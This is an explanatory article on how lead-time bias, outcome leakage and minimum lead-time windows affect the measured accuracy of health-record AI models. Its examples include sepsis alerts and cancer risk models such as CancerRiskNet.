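Lead-time bias in survival comes from a real lead time. In studies of AI models, however, a model with no lead time over doctors may still appear to detect disease early because its data are dated before the diagnosis. This error inflates the model's measured accuracy, usually its sensitivity or AUC, not survival. Corrections from screening research therefore do not apply, because researchers cannot subtract an expected lead time from a sensitivity.

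Early detection is meant to find disease that is already present, so finding it is not in itself a mistake. The important question is why the model's score was high.

### Four sources of a correct flag

Suppose researchers run a health-record model on the file of the 68-year-old woman whose pancreatic cancer doctors confirmed on 1 June 2025. They run it for four dates, each time using only the records available by that date, and it flags her every time. A retrospective study could count all four flags as early detections.

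Suppose a woman has no cancer in 2020, but the model flags her because she has a raised risk, such as from a family history of pancreatic cancer. Chari and colleagues put the lifetime risk for people with such a history, or with certain pancreatic cysts, at 3% to 60%. Doctors offer these people repeated imaging because a single scan may be done years before there is any cancer to find.

In March 2024 the patient has pancreatic cancer, but nobody suspects it. Her blood sugar has begun to rise. Developing pancreatic cancer can cause a form of diabetes that doctors often mistake for the more common type 2. A model that flags the cancer from this rise in blood sugar has detected disease that is already present.

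By April 2025 she has pain and jaundice, and her file contains liver tests and a request for an urgent scan. A doctor already suspects something serious. The requests are informative even before any results arrive, because the choice of tests depends heavily on the patient's condition (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025, *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*).

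In the last week of May, after the scan, a clinic enters a code for cancer of an unspecified digestive organ. The study counts only codes for pancreatic cancer, and the first of those is dated 1 June, so the model receives the diagnosis as an input under a different code. Albu and colleagues call this kind of error an outcome leak.

| Reason for the flag | Claim it supports | Claim it undermines |
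|---|---|---|
| Raised risk before any disease | The model can select people for monitoring or prevention | The model detected a cancer that a prompt work-up would have found |
| Hidden disease that nobody suspects | The model can detect the disease before doctors do | The model can predict the disease in people who do not yet have it |
| Disease that a doctor already suspects | The model's output agrees with doctors' judgement and might help to rank patients waiting for tests | The model gives doctors a warning they did not have |
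| The diagnosis, recorded under another code | Software can find patients whose files lack the expected code | The model can detect or predict the disease at all |

A single score can draw on several of these, and no one can tell from the score alone how much each contributes. Even a flag for hidden disease may come too late to help much. Chari and colleagues used the scans and symptoms of 128 patients to estimate that four months before diagnosis, only 6% had advanced symptoms and about half had tumours that surgeons could have removed. At diagnosis, the figures were at least 81% and 15%. The researchers therefore consider about four months the shortest useful lead time for this cancer.

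### From an earlier date to an earlier diagnosis

It is tempting to go straight from "the data predate the diagnosis" to "the model would have brought the diagnosis forward". The inference needs five premises:

1. The data were in the hospital's system on the index date, the date on which the model is supposed to make its prediction.
2. The patient already had the disease on that date.
3. No doctor was already looking for it.
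4. Someone would have acted on the flag.
5. The follow-up tests would have found the disease sooner than ordinary care did.

Staff may enter an event in a health record days after it happened, so a researcher who relies on the event's date can easily give a model information that nobody could have used on the index date. Albu and colleagues call this a temporal leak and accept that a very small one may do little harm. Researchers can check for leaks if the hospital has kept the time of entry as well as the time of the event.

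Establishing that the disease was present is much harder, because nobody observes when a cancer begins. The assumption is safer the closer the data are to the diagnosis, but a doctor is then also more likely to have begun looking for the disease. With data from the month before diagnosis, researchers can be fairly sure that the patients had cancer, but not at all sure that it was unsuspected. If the data come from three years before, they can be fairly sure that nobody suspected cancer, but the disease may not have been present yet.

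Researchers can look for signs of suspicion in orders, referrals and the stated reasons for scans, which ranked patients about as well as the images did in the study by Le and colleagues. But doctors don't always record their suspicions. A doctor may ask a patient to come back in two weeks and write nothing more. A flag can still be useful when a doctor already suspects disease. The woman in the example waited almost three months between her first symptoms and her diagnosis, and a flag in April might have shortened that wait by up to about two months.

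Retrospective data cannot show whether anyone would have acted on the flag, because nobody received it. Chari and colleagues measure lead time from the day a warning sign enters the record. A physician may not notice the sign at once, which could account for some of the delay they warn of.

Follow-up tests may also fail to find the disease, as they might after REDMOD flags a scan with no visible mass. Blood tests may miss it too. CA 19-9, a marker of pancreatic cancer, is much less sensitive three to six months before diagnosis than at diagnosis.

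The conclusion can be unlikely even if each of the five premises is likely. If each premise held for 80% of correctly flagged patients, independently of the others, all five would hold for only 33%. The real percentages are unknown and the premises are not independent, but a study that checks only the dates tests at most one of the five.

### Sensitivity as a weighted average

Studies often report one sensitivity for all their patients, although some patients' data come from the week before diagnosis and others' from years before. This overall figure averages the sensitivities for each interval before diagnosis, weighted by the share of patients in that interval. The table shows a hypothetical study of 1,000 patients.

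| Time from the data to the diagnosis | Patients | Sensitivity | Patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 600 | 90% | 540 |
| 3 to 12 months | 250 | 50% | 125 |
| More than 12 months | 150 | 20% | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | about 70% | 695 |

Leaving out the last three months before diagnosis removes 600 patients and 540 of the correct flags. The model then detects 155 of the remaining 400 cancers, or about 39%. An abstract could accurately report that the model detected 70% of cancers "up to three years before diagnosis", though more than three-quarters of its correct flags came in the final three months.

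A model's measured sensitivity also depends on the mix of patients. At a hospital where 20% of patients had data from the last three months before diagnosis, 40% from three to twelve months before and 40% from earlier, the same model would have a sensitivity of 46%, even though its ability to find cancer at any given time before diagnosis would be unchanged. Comparing two models from different studies is therefore unsafe unless the studies report the distribution of times to diagnosis.

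If every group of patients has the same controls, the overall AUC is also an average of the groups' AUCs, weighted by their numbers of patients. With AUCs of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.60 in the three rows of the table, the overall AUC would be 0.85. Without the last three months, it would be 0.69.

The 39% applies to this model and is not a limit on what any model could do with earlier data. If most of the training examples come from just before diagnosis, training rewards a model for recognising late disease. A new model trained only on earlier data might do better.

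### Reverse causation and lagged exposures

Epidemiologists encountered the same pattern when they studied whether drugs cause disease. An undiagnosed disease may produce symptoms, a doctor may prescribe a drug for them, and the drug may then appear to have caused the disease. This form of reverse causation is called protopathic bias, and Horwitz and Feinstein (1980) discuss it in *The problem of "protopathic bias" in case-control studies*. In one study of oestrogen and cancer of the womb lining, about 10% of the patients who had taken oestrogen said their doctor had prescribed it for uterine bleeding, which can be a symptom of that cancer. In another study, the same was true of seven of the 23 users.

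*Pharmacoepidemiological Evaluation in Prostate Cancer* reports that studies find a strong association between painkillers and advanced prostate cancer, especially with short-term use. The association arises because men take painkillers for pain from tumours that have already spread to the bones, not because the drugs cause the cancer.

The usual remedy is to lag the exposure, which means ignoring drug use in a set period before the diagnosis. Tamim and colleagues tried 31 lags, from zero to 30 months, in Quebec data on stomach cancer and proton pump inhibitors, which are drugs that suppress stomach acid. Among the lightest users, the odds ratio for cancer was 3.52 with no lag and 0.97 with a 30-month lag, where 1 means no association. The results levelled off at around six months, which suggests that much of the apparent risk came from prescriptions for symptoms of a cancer that was already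 present. The minimum lead-time window in AI studies similarly excludes model inputs from a set period before the diagnosis.

A six-month lag would be too short for some diseases. *Reverse causation bias*, a simulation study, considers tacrolimus ointment, an eczema treatment, and a rare skin lymphoma that doctors can mistake for eczema. Patients may use the ointment for years before the lymphoma is correctly diagnosed. *The application of lag times in cancer pharmacoepidemiology* (2023) notes that a lag can also reduce detection bias, which arises when people on a drug see doctors more often and so have more chances to be diagnosed.

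Late recording causes a similar problem even when no drug is involved. *Exposure to autoimmune disorders is associated with increased Alzheimer's disease risk* used health records in which some patients might have had dementia before anyone recorded it. The researchers first excluded everyone whose Alzheimer's diagnosis came within a year of the autoimmune one. The odds of Alzheimer's were 1.5 times as high after an autoimmune diagnosis in their cohort analysis and 1.3 times as high in their case-control analysis. With a three-year cut-off, the ratios fell to 1.3 and 1.1, and the case-control result was no longer statistically significant. A longer cut-off removes more of the bias but also excludes more patients. The case-control result is therefore hard to interpret, because that analysis had only a 13% chance of detecting an association with the three-year cut-off.

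An epidemiologist who wants to know whether oestrogen causes cancer must discard prescriptions written for bleeding, because undiagnosed cancer may have caused the bleeding and would bias the result. A model built to detect cancer can use those prescriptions, since it doesn't matter to the patient whether a prescription is a cause of the disease or a consequence. The prescription is a useful clue to hidden disease if the doctor treated the bleeding without thinking of cancer, but it adds nothing if the doctor had already arranged a biopsy.

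### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, is a hard case for early detection. It can develop within hours in patients whom staff are already watching, and doctors often begin treatment before they are certain. It is also useful to study because hospital software records the time of each order, which lets researchers estimate when doctors first acted more precisely than is usually possible in cancer studies.

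*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the original version of the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the American health-records company Epic Systems and already in use at hundreds of hospitals. The study covered 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. The model updated each patient's score every 20 minutes, and its inputs included antibiotics. The researchers took the highest score from each whole stay, then repeated the test using only scores from before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. In a third test, they also removed every score that came after an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, all of which can indicate that a doctor suspects sepsis.

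| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any of the orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The middle row follows the usual rule of using only data from before the diagnosis, and there the model did somewhat better than chance. But in 85% of the stays with sepsis, an order came before the patient met the criteria. Without the scores that followed such orders, the model could not distinguish patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion" (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Becker's Hospital Review). Epic replied that other organisations, which used the alerts differently,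 had published evidence that patients benefited.

Suspicion does not explain the whole decline, because removing later scores also leaves the model with less information. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on file at the first sign of treatment, and 79 when they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no data on doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If that 0.09 drop fairly measures how much harder earlier prediction is, the added difficulty accounts for more than half of the Epic model's 0.15 drop.

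Using the highest score may also explain part of the decline. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) notes that longer stays tend to produce higher maximum scores by chance alone. Cutting a patient's record short at the first order leaves fewer scores to choose from, which could help explain an AUC below 0.5.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, using a different type of model that hospitals can tune to their own data. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 evaluation in an emergency department, in which the new version had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test on 227,091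 visits and stays at four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for predictions made before the onset of sepsis, and from 0.80 to 0.90 for predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. When the model correctly flagged a patient before that first order, the median lead was 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the health system.

These results are much better than Michigan's earlier ones and suggest that the new version does more than reflect doctors' existing suspicions, but they have two weaknesses. First, the alerts were live, so an alert could have prompted the order that Wong and colleagues counted as the doctor's recognition. That would make the model appear to be ahead of the doctor, although the alert would also have served its purpose. Second, the study's definition of sepsis required both a culture and antibiotics, so it excluded patients whose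 sepsis nobody recognised or treated, for whom a warning would be most valuable. Sepsis rates did not change after the new version was introduced, which is some evidence that the alerts had not greatly altered who was labelled as having sepsis.

Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem of live alerts by running the second version on 198,494 visits and stays at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the north-eastern United States, without showing clinicians the scores. Under Sepsis-3, the definition most common in research, the AUC was 0.89. It did not fall when they used only scores from before orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, and they concluded that accuracy before clinical recognition was not significantly worse. However, the AUC fell to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order.

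The drop is large, but its cause is uncertain. Precision (positive predictive value) improved in the same analysis, which would be odd if the model had only lost access to doctors' suspicions. The restriction may have left a group of patients in which sepsis was more common, and it is harder to rank patients by risk when most of them are fairly ill. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, 10% of whom had sepsis, the AUC was also 0.75 with no restriction on orders.

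Which scores are counted matters as much as the cut-off time. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version, without local tuning, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. They first used one score per stay. For patients with sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else it was the highest in the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86. When they instead assessed the model hour by hour on whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the average AUC was 0.62, and the number of false alerts per correct alert rose from six to 24.

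The first method requires knowing when sepsis will begin, which clinicians don't know in advance. It also ignores false alerts from earlier in the stays of patients who later developed sepsis. The hourly method is also stricter because it compares patients only with others at the same point in their stay. Wong and colleagues also assessed individual predictions of sepsis within 12 hours and found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85, so the low figure from Boston may be partly due to the untuned model as well as the method. In the intensive-care study on evaluation strategy, which used data from Berlin and a different model, accuracy rose under every method as predictions came closer to the onset of sepsis. An average over predictions made at different times therefore depends on how many were made close to onset, just as the average in the cancer example depends on its mix.

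A model can warn of sepsis before its formal onset and still be later than a doctor would have acted. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* surveyed 153 clinicians using written descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Dutta and colleagues' model, at a balanced cut-off, gave a median warning of 3.4 hours before the same point. But clinicians reading a short case description in a survey about sepsis have an advantage over those on a busy ward. In Michigan, where the definition of sepsis was different, the median antibiotic order came only 55 minutes before patients met the criteria. If the survey fairly reflects what doctors could do when fully focused on one patient, a model might still help by drawing their attention to that patient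 sooner.

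## How a minimum lead-time window works

A minimum lead-time window is a required gap between the last data a model uses and the diagnosis. It is the simplest way to keep a doctor's suspicion out of the model, because it withholds data from the months when a doctor was most likely to suspect the disease. The gap, also called a buffer or an exclusion interval, can range from a week to several years in models that use health records.

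Two studies with the same three-month gap can still measure different things, depending on how the researchers treated the controls' records and whether they applied the gap when training the model, testing it, or both.

### Building the window

Researchers who already know the diagnosis can build the window in four steps. For the 68-year-old woman with pancreatic cancer, a three-month gap works like this:

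1. Fix the date of diagnosis, here 1 June 2025.
2. Delete everything that entered her record in the three months before that date.
3. Set the index date at the start of the gap, 1 March 2025. The model has to make its prediction from what was on file that day.
4. Set the prediction horizon, the period after the index date in which a diagnosis counts as a correct prediction. With a horizon of three years, any diagnosis up to 1 March 2028 would count.

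The model's input still includes the kidney-stone scan of March 2024 and the rise in her blood sugar, but it excludes the pain, the jaundice, the liver tests, the request for an urgent scan and the code for cancer of an unspecified digestive organ. Three months is only just enough for this patient. If her pain had begun in February, a note of it would have stayed in the data.

### The gap and the horizon

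The gap is the shortest time to diagnosis that a study accepts, and the horizon is the longest. A claim to predict cancer "within 36 months" gives only the horizon, so it also covers patients whose doctors will diagnose the cancer next week.

Diagnoses can also cluster early in the prediction horizon. *Cite What You Explore* (2026) tests predictions on MIMIC-III, a database of American hospital admissions, with a gap that excludes the first seven days. Of 31,173 admissions eligible for the heart failure test, 1,690 were followed by a first recorded diagnosis of heart failure within 365 days. More than a third of those diagnoses (595) still came within the first 30 days.

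In an early study, *Temporal Convolutional Neural Networks for Diagnosis from Lab Tests*, Razavian and Sontag (2015) set both a minimum and a maximum lead time. They used 18 common laboratory tests from 298,000 people to predict 171 diseases and conditions. For any given month, the model used the previous 36 months of results to predict which diagnoses would appear between three and 27 months later. They included the three-month gap so that the model could not "cheat" by using tests taken right before a diagnosis.

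A disease counted as diagnosed only if its code appeared in at least two different months, because some doctors record a suspected disease as if it were confirmed. But a single code by the end of the gap was enough to exclude someone. This stricter rule for exclusion makes sense because one early code may mean that a doctor was already looking for the disease. With these rules, the AUC was 0.876 for chronic kidney disease, 0.785 for heart failure and 0.778 for prostate cancer.

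### Why the controls need the same cut

Suppose researchers delete the last 12 months of every patient's record but leave the controls' records whole, and everyone in the study sees a doctor about four times a year. Only the controls then have entries from the last 12 months, so a model can separate the two groups perfectly by checking for a recent visit, without learning anything about the disease. The model would be useless in a clinic, where everyone's record runs up to the present.

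Real studies are unlikely to contain such a crude clue, but subtler ones are easy to create. Patients whose records stop a year early have fewer entries in total. If their data end in 2019 and the controls' data end in 2020, a COVID-19 test in a record is enough to identify a control.

The remedy is to give each control a substitute diagnosis date and cut the same period before it. Raviez, Wang and Delaney (2026) did this for colorectal cancer in *How Deep is the Signal?*, testing a model on general practice records from North West London for 1,008 patients and 9,582 controls. They gave each control the diagnosis date of a patient of the same sex, nearly the same age and a similar length of registration, and removed everyone's records from the 12 months before that date.

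Zeng, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TrajOnco*, studied 15 cancers in records from more than 30 American health systems. They also removed a year of records from both groups, but they used a random visit as each control's substitute diagnosis date. This makes the gap equally long for patients and controls, though it can leave the two groups with records from different calendar years or of different lengths. They also checked whether the model was simply recognising people who see doctors often. They split the people in their lung cancer test into four groups by visit frequency, and the AUC was between 0.78 and 0.80 in every group.

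In both papers, "index date" means the date of diagnosis or its substitute, not the date on which the model's data end. A reader who sees that a model used "data before the index date" therefore has to check which date the researchers meant. If they meant the date of diagnosis, the phrase alone would allow data from the day before it.

### Counting back and predicting forward

Raviez et al. and Zeng et al. count back from a known diagnosis. A working tool cannot do that, because software running at the woman's hospital on 1 March 2025 would have to score every patient on file without knowing which of them would ever have cancer. Razavian and Sontag's design is closer to this situation because it starts from a date, uses only earlier data and then looks at what happened next.

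Counting back exactly 12 months places every patient a year from diagnosis, while predicting forward from a fixed date includes patients whose time to diagnosis varies. In the hypothetical group of 100,000 people over 50, about 40 a year will be diagnosed with pancreatic cancer. If the diagnoses come evenly, ten fall in the first three months after the fixed date and 120 in the three years after that.

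Researchers who predict forward have to decide what to do with those ten people. Razavian and Sontag excluded such patients, and *Cite What You Explore* removes those whose diagnosis falls in its seven-day gap instead of relabelling them as healthy. Relabelling would penalise a model for flagging people who really are ill. But a hospital cannot exclude these patients, because nobody knows who they are when the software runs. The tool would score them too, and would probably flag most of them, since their records contain the strongest clues. Its predictive value in use could therefore be higher than the study reported, but the extra correct flags would come too late to gain much time.

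The software's schedule also affects how close scores fall to diagnosis. If it scores everyone on the same day each year, diagnoses are spread evenly over the following 12 months, and a quarter of them come within three months of the score. If it scores people whenever a new entry is added to their record, the scores cluster just before diagnosis, because ill people see doctors most often then.

### A gap in training, in testing or in both

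Suppose a model learns from complete records, in which jaundice is one of the best clues, and researchers test it on records that stop three months before diagnosis. The score fairly measures how that model performs three months ahead. But it may understate how well a model could perform, because one trained on records with the same cutoff might have learned to rely on blood sugar and weight instead.

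Suppose researchers remove the last three months before diagnosis from the training records but not from the test records. The model has less opportunity to learn how jaundice relates to the disease, but it is still tested on patients a week from diagnosis, whose records include the codes entered in those final months. Its score therefore doesn't show how well it would predict the disease three months ahead.

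Cutting both the training and the test records avoids the two problems. Raviez and colleagues did this for their colorectal cancer model. They did not cut the records for an earlier stage of training, in which the model learned to predict the next entry in the files of 3.6 million people, but those files included no one from the colorectal study. Zeng and colleagues could apply their gap only to the test records because they had no training data to cut for their main system. They gave the records to a general-purpose language model, GPT-4.1-mini, and asked it for a risk score.

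### CancerRiskNet

Placido, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tried several gaps with the same data in *A deep learning algorithm to predict risk of pancreatic cancer*. Their model, CancerRiskNet, used the sequence of each person's diagnosis codes from Danish hospitals. The data covered 6.2 million people, of whom 23,985 had pancreatic cancer. The model estimated the risk of the cancer within 3, 6, 12, 36 and 60 months of the last code it was given.

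The patients' records contained five times as many codes per month in the last three months before diagnosis as in the period from six to 12 months before. There were 95,358 codes from the last three months, 27,131 from three to six months before diagnosis, and 38,109 from six to 12 months before.

Placido and colleagues excluded disease codes recorded shortly before the pancreatic cancer diagnosis because a doctor who saw them would already suspect the cancer, and some might refer to the cancer itself. For predictions made less than six months ahead, the most influential codes included jaundice, bile duct disease, abdominal pain, weight loss and digestive tumours. Diabetes contributed more to predictions made further ahead.

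| | No gap | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, cancer within 36 months | 0.879 | 0.843 | 0.829 | 0.827 |
| Relative risk in the top 1,000 per million, cancer within 36 months | 104.7 | 47.6 | not given | not given |
| Predictive value in the top 1,000 per million, cancer within 12 months, people over 50 | 0.32 | 0.07 | not given | not given |

(The abstract gives the AUC with a three-month gap as 0.83, but the results section gives 0.843.)

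The three-month gap lowered the model's AUC advantage over chance by only about a tenth. But if a hospital followed up the 1,000 highest-scoring people out of a million, the gap would reduce the number who had cancer within a year from 320 to 70.

The AUC barely reflects this loss because it averages over all patients, while the follow-up programme depends only on those with the highest scores. Suppose 250 of every 1,000 cancer patients rank above 99.95% of controls with late codes included, but above only 90% without them. The AUC, which is the average share of controls that a patient outranks, falls by 0.25 × 0.0995, or about 0.025. A hospital that can investigate only the top 0.1% of people would no longer investigate any of those 250 patients.

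The AUC is for cancer within 36 months and the predictive value is for cancer within 12, so the two are not strictly comparable. The last three months make up a larger part of a 12-month horizon, so removing them should reduce performance more there. But even over 36 months, the relative risk in the top 1,000 fell by a little more than half, far more than one would expect from the AUC.

Age probably also helped keep the AUC up, because CancerRiskNet used it as an input, and it remains available however long the gap is. In the lung cancer test by Zeng and colleagues, the AUC was 0.785 when patients and controls had similar ages and 0.871 in a test without matching, probably because age is a strong predictor. That difference is larger than the entire drop in CancerRiskNet's AUC with a 12-month gap.

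It is unclear whether the gap applied to the test data. The article describes it as a change to training, in which the researchers removed late diagnoses from the training input and then applied each trained model to the test set. The methods do not mention cutting the test patients' records, and every interval used in the evaluation starts at zero months. However, one figure caption refers more generally to removing diagnoses before the cancer.

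The two readings explain the fall from 320 to 70 differently, depending on whether the test data were cut. Placido and colleagues made each prediction at the time of a code, and 59% of the codes from the last year before diagnosis came in the last three months. If the test predictions were spread evenly over the codes, cutting the test data would remove about 59% of the cancers due within 12 months. About 130 of the 320 correct flags would then remain if the model found the remaining cancers equally well, and only the further drop to 70 would show that those cancers were harder to find. If the test data were not cut, the whole fall comes from what the model did not learn in training. The 70 might then still include patients who were days from diagnosis, and performance three months ahead could be worse.

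The controls raise a separate problem. For people without pancreatic cancer, Placido and colleagues left out at least the last two years of each record, a sensible precaution against counting someone with an undiagnosed cancer as healthy. But some records ended because the person died. Those controls lost the codes from their final illness, while the cancer patients kept the codes from the period leading up to their diagnosis, until the start of the gap. A model could gain some accuracy by recognising that a person was becoming seriously ill, whatever the illness. Readers can't tell from the article how large this effect was.

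Even a predictive value of 7% might be useful, because it is well above the three-year risk of 1% to 2% that would justify a CT scan. Placido and colleagues treated the 70 patients as a conservative estimate of how many people would be newly identified as high-risk. However, dividing the predictive value by the corresponding relative risk of 58.7 shows that about 0.12% of the test histories from people over 50 led to cancer within a year. That is three times the yearly rate Chari and colleagues give for Americans of that age. One likely reason is that each person contributed several histories, and those who developed cancer contributed many of theirs shortly before diagnosis. At the American rate, the same model would have a predictive value of 2% to 3%, which is still above the risk that would justify a scan.

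A gap also reduces performance less in some health systems than in others. When Placido and colleagues retrained the model on American veterans' records, a three-month gap lowered the AUC only from 0.78 to 0.76. The veterans' codes were less concentrated near diagnosis, with 45% of the last year's codes in the last three months. Two systems are too few to establish a pattern, but the drop should be smaller where less of the record comes from the final work-up.

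### Record-based models from 2026

The more recent studies use wider gaps. With a gap of one year, Zeng and colleagues found AUCs from 0.64 for colorectal cancer to 0.80 for liver and lung cancer, which their system predicted best. They then repeated the test with gaps from six months to five years. Accuracy generally improved as the gap became shorter. Shortening it from 12 months to six improved accuracy substantially for colorectal cancer but made little difference for liver and lung cancer.

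If a result hardly changes with the gap, a late work-up is an unlikely explanation, but the model may be relying on long-standing risk rather than detecting disease early. For lung cancer, the events that Zeng and colleagues' system listed most often included smoking and chronic lung disease, which may precede a tumour by decades, and lung nodules, which may be the tumour itself.

Raviez and colleagues reported the lowest accuracy of the group. With a 12-month gap, their AUC for colorectal cancer rose from 0.551 with two years of history to a peak of 0.590 with 18 years. A simpler model that only counted codes peaked at 0.589, which suggests that the data, not the type of model, limited accuracy. They did not report a version without the gap, so the gap's effect on accuracy is unknown. They also matched patients and controls closely on age, which removes one of the strongest predictors of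 this cancer. Still, both Raviez and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues found that records contain little sign of colorectal cancer more than a year before diagnosis, even though the polyps that precede it may grow for ten years or longer.

*AI model may predict pancreatic cancer risk* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that Mayo Clinic researchers used the records of 6,066 patients and 33,396 controls to build a model that identifies people at high risk of pancreatic cancer up to five years before diagnosis. The AUC was 0.84 at one year before diagnosis, 0.80 at two years and 0.76 at three. At five years it was 0.853, based on a slightly smaller group of patients.

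It would be strange for a model to do better five years before diagnosis than one year before. The difference between the groups might explain it. Another possibility is that five years was the horizon and not the gap, in which case the 0.853 would include cancers that doctors diagnosed soon after the prediction. The reported figures do not settle the matter. O'Sullivan also reports that 88% of the people to whom the model gave a risk above 50% had a diagnosis within a year, so its most confident predictions mostly concerned patients who were fairly close to diagnosis. (In the general population, that percentage would be much lower.)

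If the gap was five years, many of the patients probably had no detectable cancer on the index date. If sojourn times follow an exponential distribution, as in the screening models, the share of patients whose disease was already detectable g years before diagnosis is e^(−g/m), where m is the mean sojourn time in years. With a mean of three years, the shortest in the simulation study of pancreatic cancer, 72% of patients would have had detectable disease one year before diagnosis, but only 19% five years before. With a mean of ten years, the longest in the study, the shares would be 90% and 61%. A prompt scan would therefore find no cancer in many of the people an AI model flags five years before diagnosis.

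Oncoformer, a 2026 model that combines health records with chest X-rays, had an AUC of 0.956 for diagnosing cancer and 0.869 for predicting it up to a year before diagnosis. "Up to a year" is only a maximum, and without a stated minimum, the 0.869 figure could include patients whose doctors were already investigating them for cancer.

### Choosing the width

The gap should at least cover the usual work-up, and researchers can estimate its length by counting the entries in their own data for each month before diagnosis. Raviez and colleagues chose 12 months because earlier studies had found codes surging as early as eight to ten months before a diagnosis of colorectal cancer. Some of the improvement that Zeng and colleagues found for that cancer with a six-month gap may therefore have come from investigations already under way.

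By the same test, a three-month gap is slightly too short for the Danish pancreatic data. Codes were still about 40% more frequent between three and six months before diagnosis than between six and 12 months. Widening the gap from three to six months lowered the AUC by a further 0.014, while widening it from six to 12 months lowered it by only 0.002.

A gap long enough to exclude the work-up may still be too short to help patients, because acting on a flag takes time. Chari and colleagues divide the process into the appearance of the warning sign, its discovery, the start of a work-up and the diagnosis. Suppose it takes two weeks for someone to notice the flag, four more to see the patient and six more to scan and biopsy her. A flag raised four months before the usual diagnosis would then bring the diagnosis forward by only about five weeks.

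The value of a few weeks' lead time depends on how fast the disease is progressing. In the scans that Chari and colleagues cite, surgeons could have removed 80% of the visible pancreatic tumours six to 12 months before diagnosis and 55% three to six months before. They set a minimum of four months because the disease accelerates late. That minimum would make no sense for sepsis, where a few hours matter. For patients leaving hospital, the seven days in *Cite What You Explore* may be enough to exclude diagnoses that were already in progress.

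Choosing a very wide gap to be safe has drawbacks. It leaves some patients with too little history to use. Zeng and colleagues, for example, required at least two visits before the gap began. A wide gap can also hide real warnings that come late. Chari and colleagues report that among patients whose pancreatic cancer followed a rise in blood sugar, 70% had at least four months between the two, so a four-month gap would hide that warning for the other 30%. And as the gap widens, the study gradually becomes a test of predicting future disease. Zeng and colleagues describe forecasts over weeks or months as near-term diagnosis, those over one to three years as early detection, and those over five years or more as long-term risk. They chose a one-year gap to keep their study out of the near-term category.

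No single width suits every purpose, and a study that reports only one doesn't show how much its result depends on that choice. Placido et al. and Zeng et al. were right to try several. A model that performs well with a three-month gap and poorly with a six-month gap may still be good, but its developers would need to show that three months is long enough to act.

### The case for keeping late signals

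One objection to gaps is that they discard information, such as a patient's jaundice, that a hospital would have and a working tool should use. Some patients have symptoms for months before anyone thinks of cancer, and a flag in the last three months could be valuable for them. A gap treats these patients the same as those already booked for a biopsy. Among the 1,000 people at highest risk in Denmark, the model identifies 320 cancer patients without a gap and 70 with one, and the 320 include some whose diagnosis a flag could have sped up.

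The objection is a good reason to leave the gap out of the finished product, but a weaker reason to leave it out of the evaluation. A hospital can run a model on everything in the record, while the model's developers report how much of the accuracy remains when they remove the last few months before diagnosis. The hospital can compare that result with the accuracy on the full record to see how many of the flags would come late. Developers can also report accuracy separately for each time to diagnosis. *TEDDY* (2026), which models children's diagnosis codes, does this in six bands, from the same day to more than two years.

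Instead of using a fixed gap, researchers can cut each patient's record at the first sign that a doctor suspected something, such as a relevant test order, as Kamran and colleagues did for sepsis. If nobody investigated a patient's symptoms for five months, researchers would keep those five months of data, but they would cut everything after the visit if the doctor acted at once. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) recommend this method in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* for any model meant to work before doctors recognise a problem. They advise choosing the sign in advance and repeating the analysis with other plausible signs.

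The method depends on finding a sign in the records that a doctor suspected disease. But a blood test may be routine, a note may be written days after the doctor began to worry, and a doctor may worry without ordering anything. Yang and colleagues also warn that cutting records in this way changes which patients and predictions are tested, so the fall in accuracy does not directly measure how much the model relied on doctors' judgement. For cancer, where patients may visit several clinics between first suspicion and diagnosis, a fixed gap is cruder but easier to apply and to compare between studies. Using both methods would be better than using either alone.

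### What a gap cannot remove

A minimum lead-time window doesn't exclude signs of a doctor's suspicion recorded before the window starts. If a doctor has been investigating a patient's weight loss for a year, a three-month window leaves nine months of tests and referrals in the data. The window also depends on an accurate diagnosis date. If a hospital records a diagnosis two months late, a three-month window excludes only one month of the work-up that preceded the actual diagnosis.

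Doctors' judgement also shapes records long before anyone suspects a particular disease. Razavian and Sontag noted that doctors order more glucose tests for people they suspect of having diabetes, and found that the timing of tests was predictive even with their three-month gap. When they filled in the missing results, so that the data no longer showed which tests had taken place, the model's accuracy fell. Yang and colleagues cite a much larger study, of about 42.9 million hospital stays, in which models that used only administrative data and the activity of the care team, without laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes, came close to the published accuracy of models with full records.

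This information is legitimate because it is on file when the model runs, which is why Yang and colleagues distinguish it from temporal leakage. But it may be missing where the model is most needed. A model that has learned one hospital's pattern of test orders may do worse at a hospital where doctors order tests differently, and it has less information about a patient whom no doctor has thought to test.

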